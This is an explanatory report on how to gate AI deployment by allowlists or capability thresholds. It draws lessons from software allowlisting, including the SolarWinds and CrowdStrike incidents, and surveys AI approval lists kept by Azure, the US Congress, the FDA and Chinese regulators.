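# Allowlists and capability thresholds for deciding which AI systems may be deployed

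## What a deployment gate is and the two ways to build one

A deployment gate is a rule or procedure for deciding whether an AI system may go into use. A government agency runs one when it decides which chatbots its staff may use, and an AI developer runs one when it decides whether a newly trained model is fit for release. There are two basic ways to build a gate. With an allowlist, the operator lists approved systems, usually by name and version, and refuses all others. With a capability threshold, the operator sets a level of measured or judged ability and allows systems below it to go into use, while requiring stronger safeguards for any others it allows, if it allows them at all. Safeguards are measures that limit the harm a capable model could do, such as a filter on its answers, restrictions on access, or protection against theft.

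Both designs presuppose some view of what the thing is that passes or fails, and here ordinary usage is a poor guide.

### Weights, system layer and product

The word "model" covers several different objects. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between a model and a system ambiguous and inconsistent across them. They propose a narrow definition of a model as trained parameters, mostly numbers called weights, and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. They define a system as one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these and any other components.

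Sun and colleagues classify a component of a working language model as part of the model itself if it is made of trained parameters. This includes the weights and any fine-tuning adapter, a small set of extra trained weights that a developer attaches to a finished model to adjust it. It excludes the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before the user's text), any database that the system searches for facts, and the temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of words is. Filters are harder to classify because many of them are small trained models. Sun and colleagues allow that a trained filter might count as part of a model, but they treat filters as system components when they discuss regulation. That treatment suits a gate better, because a provider can replace a filter without changing the main model's weights. The system layer is therefore everything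 around the model that shapes its output: prompts, filters, tools, and the routing that sends a request to one model or another.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls the product that people open the "surface", a level above the system layer. It notes that a chatbot and a programming interface (API) from the same provider can behave differently under the same model name. Products from different sellers can also differ. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering to OpenAI's GPT-5 models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not have that filtering.

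In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable 5, separate classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to extract the model's abilities to train a competitor. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the answer. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. It also planned a configuration for selected biomedical researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. An approval that named only the shared model's weights would cover products with very different risks, and would leave out Opus 4.8, which writes some of Fable 5's answers.

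In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court held the app's developers at fault because system-level components had elicited the output. A customer would have learned very little about the app from an approval of the underlying model.

### Snapshots and aliases

An operator who wants to approve a model by name also has to know whether the name identifies a snapshot or is an alias. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a name that the provider can redirect from one snapshot to another. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the alias gpt-5.6 routed requests to gpt-5.6-sol, one of three models in the GPT-5.6 family.

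The form of a model name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a developer documentation page, explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same form, is itself a snapshot. Anthropic commits to keeping the weights constant for the life of a snapshot identifier, but the same page warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall count a change as a silent update if it materially affects behaviour and the provider does not disclose it with a named version and a date, even if the weights stay the same.

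### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A threshold can measure a model's capabilities or its propensities. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability, roughly, as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and propensities as its behavioural tendencies. The paper's example is a model that knows how to instruct somebody to develop a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. This model has the capability without the propensity, so it would look dangerous in a test of capability and safe in a test of behaviour.

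Most published company policies set their limits on capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it compared. METR also quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may add propensities, meaning how a model tends to behave.

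Limits on behaviour are harder to write down than limits on capability. A model that is better at hacking is more dangerous, so a single upper limit is enough. A tendency such as risk aversion can be too strong or too weak, so *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) gives each test item a lower and an upper bound. It also uses system prompts to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3, which implies that a behaviour score describes a model together with its prompt. The model's tools also matter. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answers to short hypothetical questions are unlikely to represent what it does as an agent, when software feeds it live information and turns its output into actions, though they concede that the evidence for this is preliminary.

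Capability also depends on the tools and filters deployed with the weights. Anthropic reported that access to a file-based memory improved Fable 5's play at a card game three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. Filters can reduce capability. With its classifiers set to block, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks, though the tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. A capability score therefore has to be reported with the configuration that produced it.

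### The two rules

Write *x* for the system that somebody wants to deploy, id(*x*) for the identifier under which the provider offers it, and *L* for the set of approved identifiers. The allowlist rule is:

> Permit *x* if and only if id(*x*) is in *L*.

A denylist is a list of forbidden items, with everything not on it permitted. With *D* for the set of forbidden identifiers, the rule is:

> Permit *x* if and only if id(*x*) is not in *D*.

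For a threshold, write *s*(*x*) for the measured score on a test of some dangerous ability, *τ* for the limit, *R* for the set of required safeguards and *G*(*x*) for the safeguards actually in place:

> Permit *x* if and only if *s*(*x*) < *τ*, or *s*(*x*) ≥ *τ* and every member of *R* is in *G*(*x*).

Where several abilities are dangerous, the system has to satisfy the rule for each of them.

The two branches of the threshold rule follow the practice of AI companies. A version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from before version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, allowed deployment if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly requires the company to sufficiently minimise the associated risks before it deploys a model that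 reaches the "High" threshold.

Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far away" amounts to a safety margin *m*, so the test becomes *s*(*x*) < *τ* − *m*, which allows for a score that understates the model's capability. Anthropic also required a follow-up assessment of any model that relied on the safeguards, to confirm that it did not need stronger ones. In effect, this sets a second, higher limit.

The capability score should come from the model with its safeguards off, and the safeguards should be tested separately. If the tester leaves the filter on and the system scores near zero, it passes as incapable under the formula's first branch, and nobody checks whether the filter is good enough to satisfy the second.

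The rules differ most in how they treat a system that nobody has reviewed. An allowlist blocks it even if it is harmless, while a denylist admits it even if it is dangerous. A threshold cannot decide the case by itself, because *s*(*x*) has no value until someone runs the test, so the operator has to add a default. Refusing untested systems makes the threshold work like an allowlist for them, and presuming that they fall below the limit makes it work like a denylist.

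In computer security, the undecided cases go on a graylist. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the older terms whitelist and blacklist and defines a graylist as a list of items that no one has yet established as benign or malicious. For these items, it suggests asking the user to decide or notifying an administrator that the item needs a review before use.

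### An invented example

Suppose an agency wants a chatbot for its staff and worries that the model could help someone break into computers. It decides that a model may be deployed if it solves fewer than 20 of 100 hacking tasks with its filter off. One that solves 20 or more may be deployed only if its filter stops at least 95 of 100 harmful test requests.

In January the agency tests snapshot 1 of a model. The snapshot solves 35 tasks, which is over the limit, but passes because its filter stops 97 requests. The agency approves it and adds its identifier to a list. At this point the list and the threshold agree, because the list records the test result.

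In April the provider loosens the filter, perhaps because customers complain that it blocks harmless questions. The filter now stops 80 of the 100 requests, but the model's weights and identifier don't change. In July the provider releases snapshot 2, which is as skilled as the first but has a filter that stops 99 of the requests.

| System | Meets the agency's standard? | Allowlist from January | Threshold, tests rerun | Threshold, January results only |
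|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot 1 with the April filter | No | Admits it | Refuses it | Admits it |
| Snapshot 2 | Yes | Refuses it | Admits it | Has no score; the default applies |

The list gives the wrong result in both cases, and the threshold gives the right result only if the agency has run the tests again. If the agency relies on its January results and refuses untested systems, it will make the same two mistakes with the threshold as with the list. Nothing in the identifier would prompt a new test in April, so the agency would have to test on a schedule or hear of the change from the provider.

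The tests must also be accurate. Suppose the provider had loosened the filter slightly, so that it really stops 93% of harmful requests, which is below the standard. In a test of 100 independently drawn harmful requests, the filter would still stop 95 or more about 29% of the time, and the agency would wrongly pass it.

The agency could fix the allowlist by listing the filter version along with the snapshot, so that the April change would end the approval, provided the agency could see the change. It could also review snapshot 2 promptly. These fixes may take a lot of work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it would update and refine the safeguards afterwards, and under a list this strict, each adjustment would require another review. Rerunning the threshold tests after every adjustment would not obviously take less work.

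### Questions for the builders of a gate

The builders of either kind of gate have to settle five questions. The first is what an approval identifies: a set of weights, a snapshot behind a particular filter, or a whole product. The second is whether testers measure capability or behaviour, and with which safeguards and tools switched on. This applies even to a pure allowlist, since somebody had a reason for putting each name on it. The third is how large a change must be to end an approval. The agency in the example would want to hear about the April filter, though probably not about every correction to a system prompt. The fourth is who checks, given that the provider can see the weights, filters and routing while the customer usually sees only a name. The fifth is how the operator withdraws an approval once staff depend on the system, including who has the authority to do it, on what evidence,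 and how soon the system must stop running.

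## How software allowlists work and where they fail

A software allowlist controls which programs can run on a computer. It can stop malware that nobody has seen before, which conventional antivirus software is likely to miss because it works from a denylist of known malware. Organisations have used software allowlists for well over a decade, and have had to work out what an approval should identify and how to keep it current.

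Much of what follows draws on two official guides, the American one by Sedgewick and colleagues and one from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. The directorate calls allowlisting "application control".

The guides differ on what counts as an allowlist. Sedgewick and colleagues accept a company's own app store as a form of allowlisting for mobile phones, since staff can get only the apps the company has put there. The Australian agency does not count a portal for installing approved programs, because its definition requires that only approved programs can run, and a portal alone does not block programs that arrive another way.

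### From inventory to updating

Administrators start with an inventory of the programs that the organisation wants to allow. Sedgewick and colleagues describe two ways of building it. The organisation can take a vendor's records of known good programs and add its own records for software written in-house, or it can scan a freshly built computer that no ordinary user has touched. A scan of a computer already in use might record malware as approved. The inventory also has to cover the libraries, scripts, installers and drivers that the programs use. Allowlisting products vary in how finely they can control these components, and some can only allow or block a whole scripting language, not individual scripts.

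The administrators then choose an attribute the computer will use to identify each approved item, such as its location or its publisher's signature. The list's security depends mostly on this choice.

Before blocking anything, administrators run the allowlist in a monitoring mode, also called audit mode. Every program still runs, including malware, but the system logs whatever is not on the list. Administrators can then use the log to find legitimate programs they forgot to include. Sedgewick and colleagues advise testing software updates in particular at this stage. They warn that an allowlisting product might be unsuitable if administrators would have to switch it off to install security patches.

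In enforcement mode, the strict setting blocks everything not on the list. A looser setting lets the user or an administrator decide whether to run graylisted files. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend enforcing the list on a small number of computers first, because a problem on one computer is likely to recur on others. The Australian Signals Directorate advises logging the programs the system allows as well as those it blocks, ideally with the file name, the time and the user.

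An allowlist needs updating for as long as it is in use. If nobody adds the new version of a program, the program may stop working, and if nobody removes the old version, people can keep running software with known security flaws. The Australian guidance calls for a formal process for changing the rules and a check of them at least once a year. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that an organisation will need dedicated staff for this work, and they consider allowlisting generally infeasible for home and small-office computers without central management.

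### What a match proves

A cryptographic hash is a short value calculated from the whole contents of a file. Changing a single character in the file gives a different hash, and if the method is strong, nobody can in practice make a second file with the same hash. To create a digital signature, the publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the key's holder signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

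| Attribute | What a match proves | When the rule needs changing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| File name | The file has the expected name | When the name changes | Anyone can give a malicious file the same name |
| File path | The file is in an approved folder | When the program moves | Anyone who can write to the folder can add a program |
| Publisher's signature | The holder of the publisher's key signed this file | When there is a new publisher or a new key | It covers old versions with known flaws and anything the publisher signs later |
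| Cryptographic hash | The file is identical to one on the list | With every new version | It cannot show that the listed file was safe |

The Australian Signals Directorate rejects approval based on file names or any other attribute that is easy to change. It accepts paths only if the computer's permissions prevent unauthorised changes to the folder and its files. It wants publisher rules to specify both the publisher and the product, which lets an organisation approve one of a vendor's programs without approving the others.

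In AppLocker, an allowlisting tool built into Windows, an administrator can narrow a publisher rule further by limiting it to one version of a product. Such a rule might need changing when a new version comes out, according to Microsoft's *Understanding the publisher rule condition in AppLocker*. Publisher rules can't cover unsigned files. For those, Microsoft's *Understanding the file hash rule condition in AppLocker* describes hashes as more secure than paths.

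### Exactness against upkeep

The choice between hashes and signatures is the central trade-off in software allowlisting. Write *h*(*f*) for the hash of a file *f*, *H* for the set of approved hashes and *K* for the set of approved publishers' keys. The hash rule is:

> Permit *f* if and only if *h*(*f*) is in *H*.

The publisher rule is:

> Permit *f* if and only if *f* carries a valid signature from a key in *K*.

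The hash rule permits a fixed set of files, and somebody has had the chance to examine each of them. The publisher rule permits more files every time the publisher signs something. This lets a security patch run on the day it arrives, but it is dangerous because the organisation has approved files that do not yet exist.

Hash lists can take much more upkeep than publisher lists. If an office approves 200 programs, and each receives a monthly patch that replaces 30 files, a hash list would need 72,000 new entries a year. A publisher list would need none unless a publisher changed its key. For signed files, Microsoft's *Understanding AppLocker rule condition types* recommends publisher rules.

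Hash lists also work poorly for rare files. In *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, Li, Roundy and colleagues studied billions of program files that appeared on 100 million computers over 12 months. Counting identical copies as one file, 94% of the files were present on only one computer, and among these, harmless files outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1. The figures imply an average of roughly twenty or more one-off files per computer over the year. A shared catalogue of known good hashes is unlikely to contain such files, and a rule that blocked them all would mostly block harmless software.

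A strict hash list can also delay urgent patches, because the organisation has to review and list the new files before they can run. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Strategies to mitigate cybersecurity incidents* calls for organisations to patch or otherwise mitigate "extreme risk" flaws within 48 hours. If the review takes longer than that, the organisation has to keep running the flawed software or stop using it.

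Most allowlisting products therefore let an administrator designate some software, such as the program that installs patches, as a trusted updater. The system then automatically approves any file that the updater adds or changes. Even if the list consists of exact hashes, whoever controls the updater controls what goes on it. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that compromising a trusted entity could compromise the allowlist and the computers it protects.

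They also describe cross-signing, in which the vendor and the organisation both sign each program. The vendor's signature shows that the program is authentic, and the organisation's shows that the organisation has approved it. The organisation then again has to decide whether to approve each new version, and do the work that decision requires.

### Malicious code with a valid signature: SolarWinds, 2020

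On 13 December 2020, the security company FireEye disclosed that attackers had inserted malware into updates for Orion, SolarWinds' software for monitoring networks and applications. FireEye named the malware SUNBURST in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). In *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory report, Pearce writes that SolarWinds had signed the affected file and that it was first delivered to customers in March 2020, about nine months before the disclosure.

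Tenable's *Solorigate* explains that the attackers inserted their code during SolarWinds' build process, which turns source code into a finished product. The company then signed the result as usual. In a filing of 14 December, SolarWinds estimated that "fewer than 18,000" customers had an active installation containing the backdoor, a hidden means of access. The estimate does not show how many of those customers the attackers went on to exploit. According to the White House's *FISMA FY 2020 Annual Report to Congress* (2021), the wider attack, which exploited SolarWinds software among other products, gave access to many information systems at several federal agencies and US companies.

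A rule that trusted SolarWinds as a publisher would have admitted the file, even if the rule had been limited to Orion. A hash list would have blocked the new file at first, but probably not for long. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend checking a patch's digital signature to confirm that it is legitimate, then adding its hash to the list. This file would have passed because its signature was genuine. Only an examination of what the file did could have caught it. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) reports that the backdoor stayed dormant at first, so a brief trial might have found nothing.

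Hashes were more useful for the clean-up, because a rule that trusts the publisher's key cannot distinguish a malicious file from the other files the company has signed. Once investigators know which file is malicious, responders can search other computers for its hash.

### Approved software with new data: CrowdStrike, July 2024

The CrowdStrike outage involved no attacker and no change to the approved program. CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each protected computer. The company issues new versions of the sensor, which contain code, and between those releases it sends Rapid Response Content, which gives the sensor new patterns of suspicious activity to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes this content as "configuration data" and distinguishes it from code.

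In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor version with a new template for these patterns. The template defined 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first several updates used a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing one. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent an update with a specific pattern in field 21. The company's checking tool was built as if the sensor supplied 21 values, so it passed the update. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of the data in memory and crashed Windows.

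The update crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). By 29 July, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

No approval of the sensor would have prevented the crash. The update did not change the sensor's hash or signature. CrowdStrike also puts each new sensor version through a Microsoft certification programme, but those tests use the content files current at the time, and the file that caused the crash came later.

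An organisation could in principle also have put the content files on its allowlist, since many products can monitor configuration files. But it would then have had to approve each update to a service that CrowdStrike designed to respond quickly to new threats. A new hash would have shown only that the file had changed, which was expected with each update.

CrowdStrike's remedies included better tests and a check to stop the sensor from reading beyond its data. The company also began releasing new content in stages, starting with a small group of computers, and let customers control where and when updates arrive. These last two changes limit the damage from a bad update even if every test misses the fault.

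### What allowlists prevent and who uses them

There is little published evidence on how much harm allowlisting prevents. The Australian Signals Directorate estimated that at least 85% of the intrusions it dealt with in 2011 used unsophisticated techniques that four measures together, including allowlisting, would have mitigated. That figure does not measure the effect of allowlisting alone. ICS-CERT, a US government team that handled security incidents in industrial control systems, judged that allowlisting alone would have mitigated 38% of the incidents reported to it in 2014 and 2015, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2016).

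Both figures are more than ten years old, and both are officials' judgements about what would have happened otherwise, not comparisons of similar organisations with and without an allowlist. They also leave out intrusions that nobody noticed or reported.

Experts rate application control highly, although the statistical evidence for it is weaker. The Australian Signals Directorate gives it the highest effectiveness rating, "essential", and gives antivirus software that relies on signatures of known malware the lowest, "limited". It rates the upfront cost of application control as high, and the maintenance cost and likely user resistance as medium. The agency drew on its experience of responding to incidents and testing government systems to set these ratings. It does not consider an allowlist sufficient by itself, because attackers can misuse approved programs. Its guidance therefore recommends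 adding Microsoft's denylist of certain programs that most allowlists would otherwise permit.

Since July 2022, Australia's non-corporate federal bodies have had to reach level two on a maturity scale from zero to three for application control and seven other security measures. In *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate reported that 48% of the federal bodies it surveyed had reached that level for application control in 2024–25. The figure was 57% in 2022–23 and 36% in 2023–24.

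The fall to 36% followed a change in the standard. In November 2023 the agency raised the requirements for the second level, which now include a yearly review of the rules and the use of Microsoft's denylist. Bodies that had not taken these steps dropped below the level even if their systems had not changed, so the fall does not mean that a fifth of these bodies abandoned their allowlists. The survey had a 94% response rate, but it relies on self-reporting and excludes private companies. Still, it shows that fewer than half of the respondents met the standard three years after it became compulsory for many of them.

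### What carries over to AI

An organisation that downloads a model's weights can hash the file to confirm that it is running the copy it approved. This protects against tampering as well as it does for any other file. But a hash identifies the file's contents and does not describe the model's behaviour, which also depends on the system layer. The same CrowdStrike sensor similarly behaved differently when it received new data.

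A hash also doesn't show how much a model has changed. Changing one weight slightly produces a new hash, and so does replacing the whole model. An organisation can treat a new hash as a signal to look at the model again, but can't use it to decide whether a short check is enough.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's computers, so the customer cannot hash them. The customer can confirm which company it has connected to, but has to trust that company about which model is answering. Approving a hosted model is therefore closest to a publisher rule for one product or version. Approving an alias also makes the provider a trusted updater, because any model the provider assigns to the alias is approved automatically.

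The procedures for software allowlists carry over to AI more easily than the hashes do. An agency can log which AI models its staff use before blocking any, and can release a new snapshot to a few people first. It also has to enforce its list of approved models, because a list on an internal website, like an installation portal, doesn't stop staff from using anything else. However, staged release will catch fewer problems with AI. The faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers, which was obvious to users. A model that has become slightly more willing to help with a harmful request will still answer ordinary questions as usual, so the first users may have no reason to report anything.

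## Lists of approved AI models

Companies, legislatures and regulators already keep lists of approved AI systems. An entry can be one numbered version of a model, a chatbot subscription, a medical device or an online service. What the entry covers determines how much the supplier can change before the approval stops applying.

### Model versions on Azure

The closest equivalent to a software allowlist is a policy in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, that restricts which AI models an organisation's developers can deploy. According to Microsoft's documentation, an administrator fills in two lists, one of publishers and one of individual models, whose identifiers end in a version number. The documentation's example leaves the publisher list empty and allows only version 3 of gpt-35-turbo. Developers who try to deploy a model that isn't allowed get an error message.

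Choosing between the two lists is similar to choosing between publisher rules and hash rules for software. However, even a model version's identifier does not cover the content filter around the model.

Azure enforces the list, but the organisation decides which models go on it and whether to review them first. The policy applies only to deployments in the part of Azure that the administrator selects, so it can't stop an employee from opening a chatbot on a website.

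### Products approved for Congress

In March 2026 the US Senate's administrative office approved three chatbots for use with Senate data: Microsoft Copilot Chat, Google Workspace with Gemini Chat, and OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise. The memo, which appears in full in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*, gives no model versions and has no rule for when a supplier changes the model behind a product.

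That is partly defensible, because the memo's assurances are mainly about data. Copilot Chat receives Senate data only if a user puts it in a prompt, and it runs in Microsoft's government cloud. Both can stay true whichever model generates the answers. But staff can learn little from such an approval about whether the answers are accurate or whether the model has changed since the review.

An approval can also depend on the kind of data. According to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*, the Senate adopted a framework in October 2025 with one tier for non-sensitive data and another for official Senate data. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot were the first products approved for the official-data tier. In 2023 the Senate had allowed ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chat only for research and evaluation, or with non-sensitive data.

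Clocker (2024) wrote in testimony that lawyers and cybersecurity staff in the House of Representatives reviewed the same three chatbots. House staff are now also allowed to use Anthropic's Claude, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. The Senate memo does not list Claude. WDBO, a Florida radio station, noted that Anthropic was in a dispute with the Trump administration at the time. Neither chamber publishes its list or its criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude was left out because of the dispute, a security problem or an unfinished review.

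### Medical devices authorised by the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises AI-enabled medical devices one at a time. Its public list gives each device's name, company, submission number, decision date, medical field and product code, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The list had 1,614 entries after its September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

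Of the 1,247 devices on an earlier version of the list, 96% were cleared through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. This comparison need not include a trial of whether patients do better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked 34 of 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials and found only three with studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search may have missed some trials, and a tool that measures an organ on a scan may be useful even if no one has studied its effect on deaths. But a device's presence on the list is much better evidence that the FDA reviewed it than that it improves anyone's health.

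The list also records authorisations rather than granting them. According to FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, the agency adds some devices late, when it has not yet published a summary of its decision. A hospital that refused every device missing from the list would therefore refuse some that it could legally use. Separate FDA rules determine which later changes to an authorised device need a new submission.

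No FDA-authorised medical device used generative AI as of September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. In August the FDA asked for comments on a possible way to assess such devices, loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify. A device would first undergo benchmark tests, and then its maker would confirm its performance in clinical use. This approach would set a minimum level of measured competence for getting onto the list, whereas thresholds for dangerous abilities set a maximum.

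### Services filed with the Chinese government

China has the largest of these systems that cover general-purpose chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, reported in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications had completed registration, a lighter procedure for products that call an already filed model through an API or by other direct means. The requirements apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include most chatbots and image generators open to the public.

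The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies, sets out the steps for filing. The company obtains a form from the provincial regulator, carries out its own safety assessment, and submits documents that include its blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for labelling training data. It also supplies test accounts, some with its additional moderation and some without, so that testers can examine the model separately from the moderation. The provincial regulator reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes the documents or the model and tries again. If it passes, the national regulator conducts another review and issues a filing number.

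SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), a Chinese national standard in force since November 2025, sets security requirements for training data, models and safety measures. China's rules also require chatbot output to reflect "core socialist values". Insiders who spoke to Bit Wise for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* agreed that the official tests focus on content.

Article 17 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI requires providers to make, update and cancel filings, but it does not define how large a change to a model must be to require an update. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026) advises that changing a model's weights may require a full filing, while changing only the product's interface normally does not. This advice is a practitioner's interpretation, not law, and Sabio's firm sells help with these procedures. An entry may also cover only certain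 hardware. In November 2026 Apple's AI service completed a filing that added tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

In September and October 2026 the regulator recorded 133 new filings and one changed filing, although more than 1,100 services were already on the list. Chinese models change more often than that. On 9 October, for example, one platform withdrew three models in the GLM-5 series and recommended GLM-5.3 instead, according to CloudBase's *Notice on the Offline of GLM-5 Series Models*. The regulator therefore probably does not publish a change for every model update. Providers might file major versions as new services, settle smaller updates informally with the regulator, or not report them, and the published totals do not distinguish between these possibilities.

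### Why a register is not an allowlist

Observers have disagreed about whether China's system is really an allowlist, and the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise contrasts the views of two scholars of Chinese AI policy. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observation that many companies merely had to register their safety assessments. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators had turned registration into something closer to a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. Bit Wise's 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers support Sheehan's account. The lawyers described repeated rounds of testing and fine-tuning before launch. A company could not formally fail, but it could remain stuck in the process for a long time. The Guangzhou guide describes the same cycle of testing and resubmission.

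*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers but deliberately gives the registering authority no power to license models or impose standards on them. Developers of the most capable models would have to register them before public deployment and report details such as their size, training data, computing power, security measures and test results. The authority could fine developers that failed to register, and companies using these models would have to check that the models were registered.

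That last duty makes the register resemble an allowlist, since a company would have to refuse an unregistered model. However, a developer could register a model with alarming test results as long as it reported them, while a reviewer for an allowlist can refuse to add the model because of those results. A government can use a register to learn which models exist and whom to contact about them, but it needs another rule to keep a dangerous model out of use.

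The proposed register would also be too coarse to work as a list of exact versions. Developers could group models into families and keep full information only for the most capable model on each measure. They would confirm or update their entries twice a year, so an entry could be nearly six months out of date.

A register can become an allowlist even if it is still called a register. China's 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms let companies file up to ten working days after launching a service. For public chatbots, the regulator now tests the model before launch and can refuse to issue a filing number.

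| System | What an entry names | Review before entry | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure policy | A publisher, or a model and version | Left to the organisation | A new version needs a new entry, unless its publisher is approved |
| Senate approvals | A product, for one class of data | Risk assessment with unpublished criteria | No rule in the memo |
| FDA authorisation | A device and its maker | Usually comparison with an existing device | Some changes need a new submission |
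| Chinese filing | A service and its provider | Documents and tests, mainly of content | The provider must update the filing, but the size of change is unclear |
| Proposed register | A model or family | None | The developer confirms or updates the entry twice a year |

Users of a list need to know what its reviewers checked for. A chatbot can meet the Senate's standards for data security and the Chinese regulator's standards for content, and still be able to help someone break into a computer network.

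### Denylists

A government can write a denylist much faster than an allowlist, because it only has to decide about the product it wants to exclude. In 2025 several governments, including those of Australia and Taiwan, barred the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from official devices. They did not have to review its competitors, and the bans did not show that those competitors were safe. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so other companies can run the models in their own products. A ban that names only DeepSeek's app would leave those products available.

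A product can move from a banned list to an approved one. The US House banned its staff from using Microsoft Copilot in 2024 and adopted it the following year, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025).

### What named approval makes easier

The main legal advantage of a list is that people can look up a product's status. A Chinese application already online must display the name of the model it uses and a filing or launch number. Using names also keeps legal instructions short, as in the US order of June 2026 that named two Anthropic models. But looking up a name is not always simple. Sabio warns that a Chinese model's official name may differ from its brand name, and that one provider may have separate filings for different versions.

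A list also makes enforcement easier, since an inspector can check for a filing number without testing the model. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that Chinese regulators acted against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign. Missing filings were one of the campaign's targets, but it is unclear from the total how many products lacked one. The campaign does show that a legal requirement to be on a list doesn't by itself keep unlisted products off the market. Azure's error message is more effective at blocking unlisted models, but only on Azure's own platform.

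Each entry can also identify someone to hold responsible. McKernon and colleagues compare this with company registration, which gives a court or regulator a named party to pursue. With AI, several parties may be responsible. Sabio notes that a Chinese company building on a filed model still has to run its own filters and handle complaints, so the model provider's entry does not establish who is at fault when the application causes harm.

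### The costs of slow listing

The most serious practical objection is that reviews take longer than the time between model releases. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) told a House subcommittee that approvals taking more than a year were "not uncommon" and that some submissions never received a formal answer. Wilson, who used to work for the committee that oversees the House's administration, was asking for $500,000 to improve the process, and gave no average or count. Wilson plausibly attributes the delays to putting every tool through the same review regardless of risk.

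The effect of a delay depends on how often new versions appear. Suppose a supplier releases one every *d* months, and each immediately enters a review lasting *r* months. If *r* is shorter than *d*, the newest version is on the list for a fraction (*d* − *r*)/*d* of the time. With a release every four months and a two-month review, the newest version is on the list half the time. If the review takes twelve months instead, the newest version is never on the list, and staff are always three releases behind.

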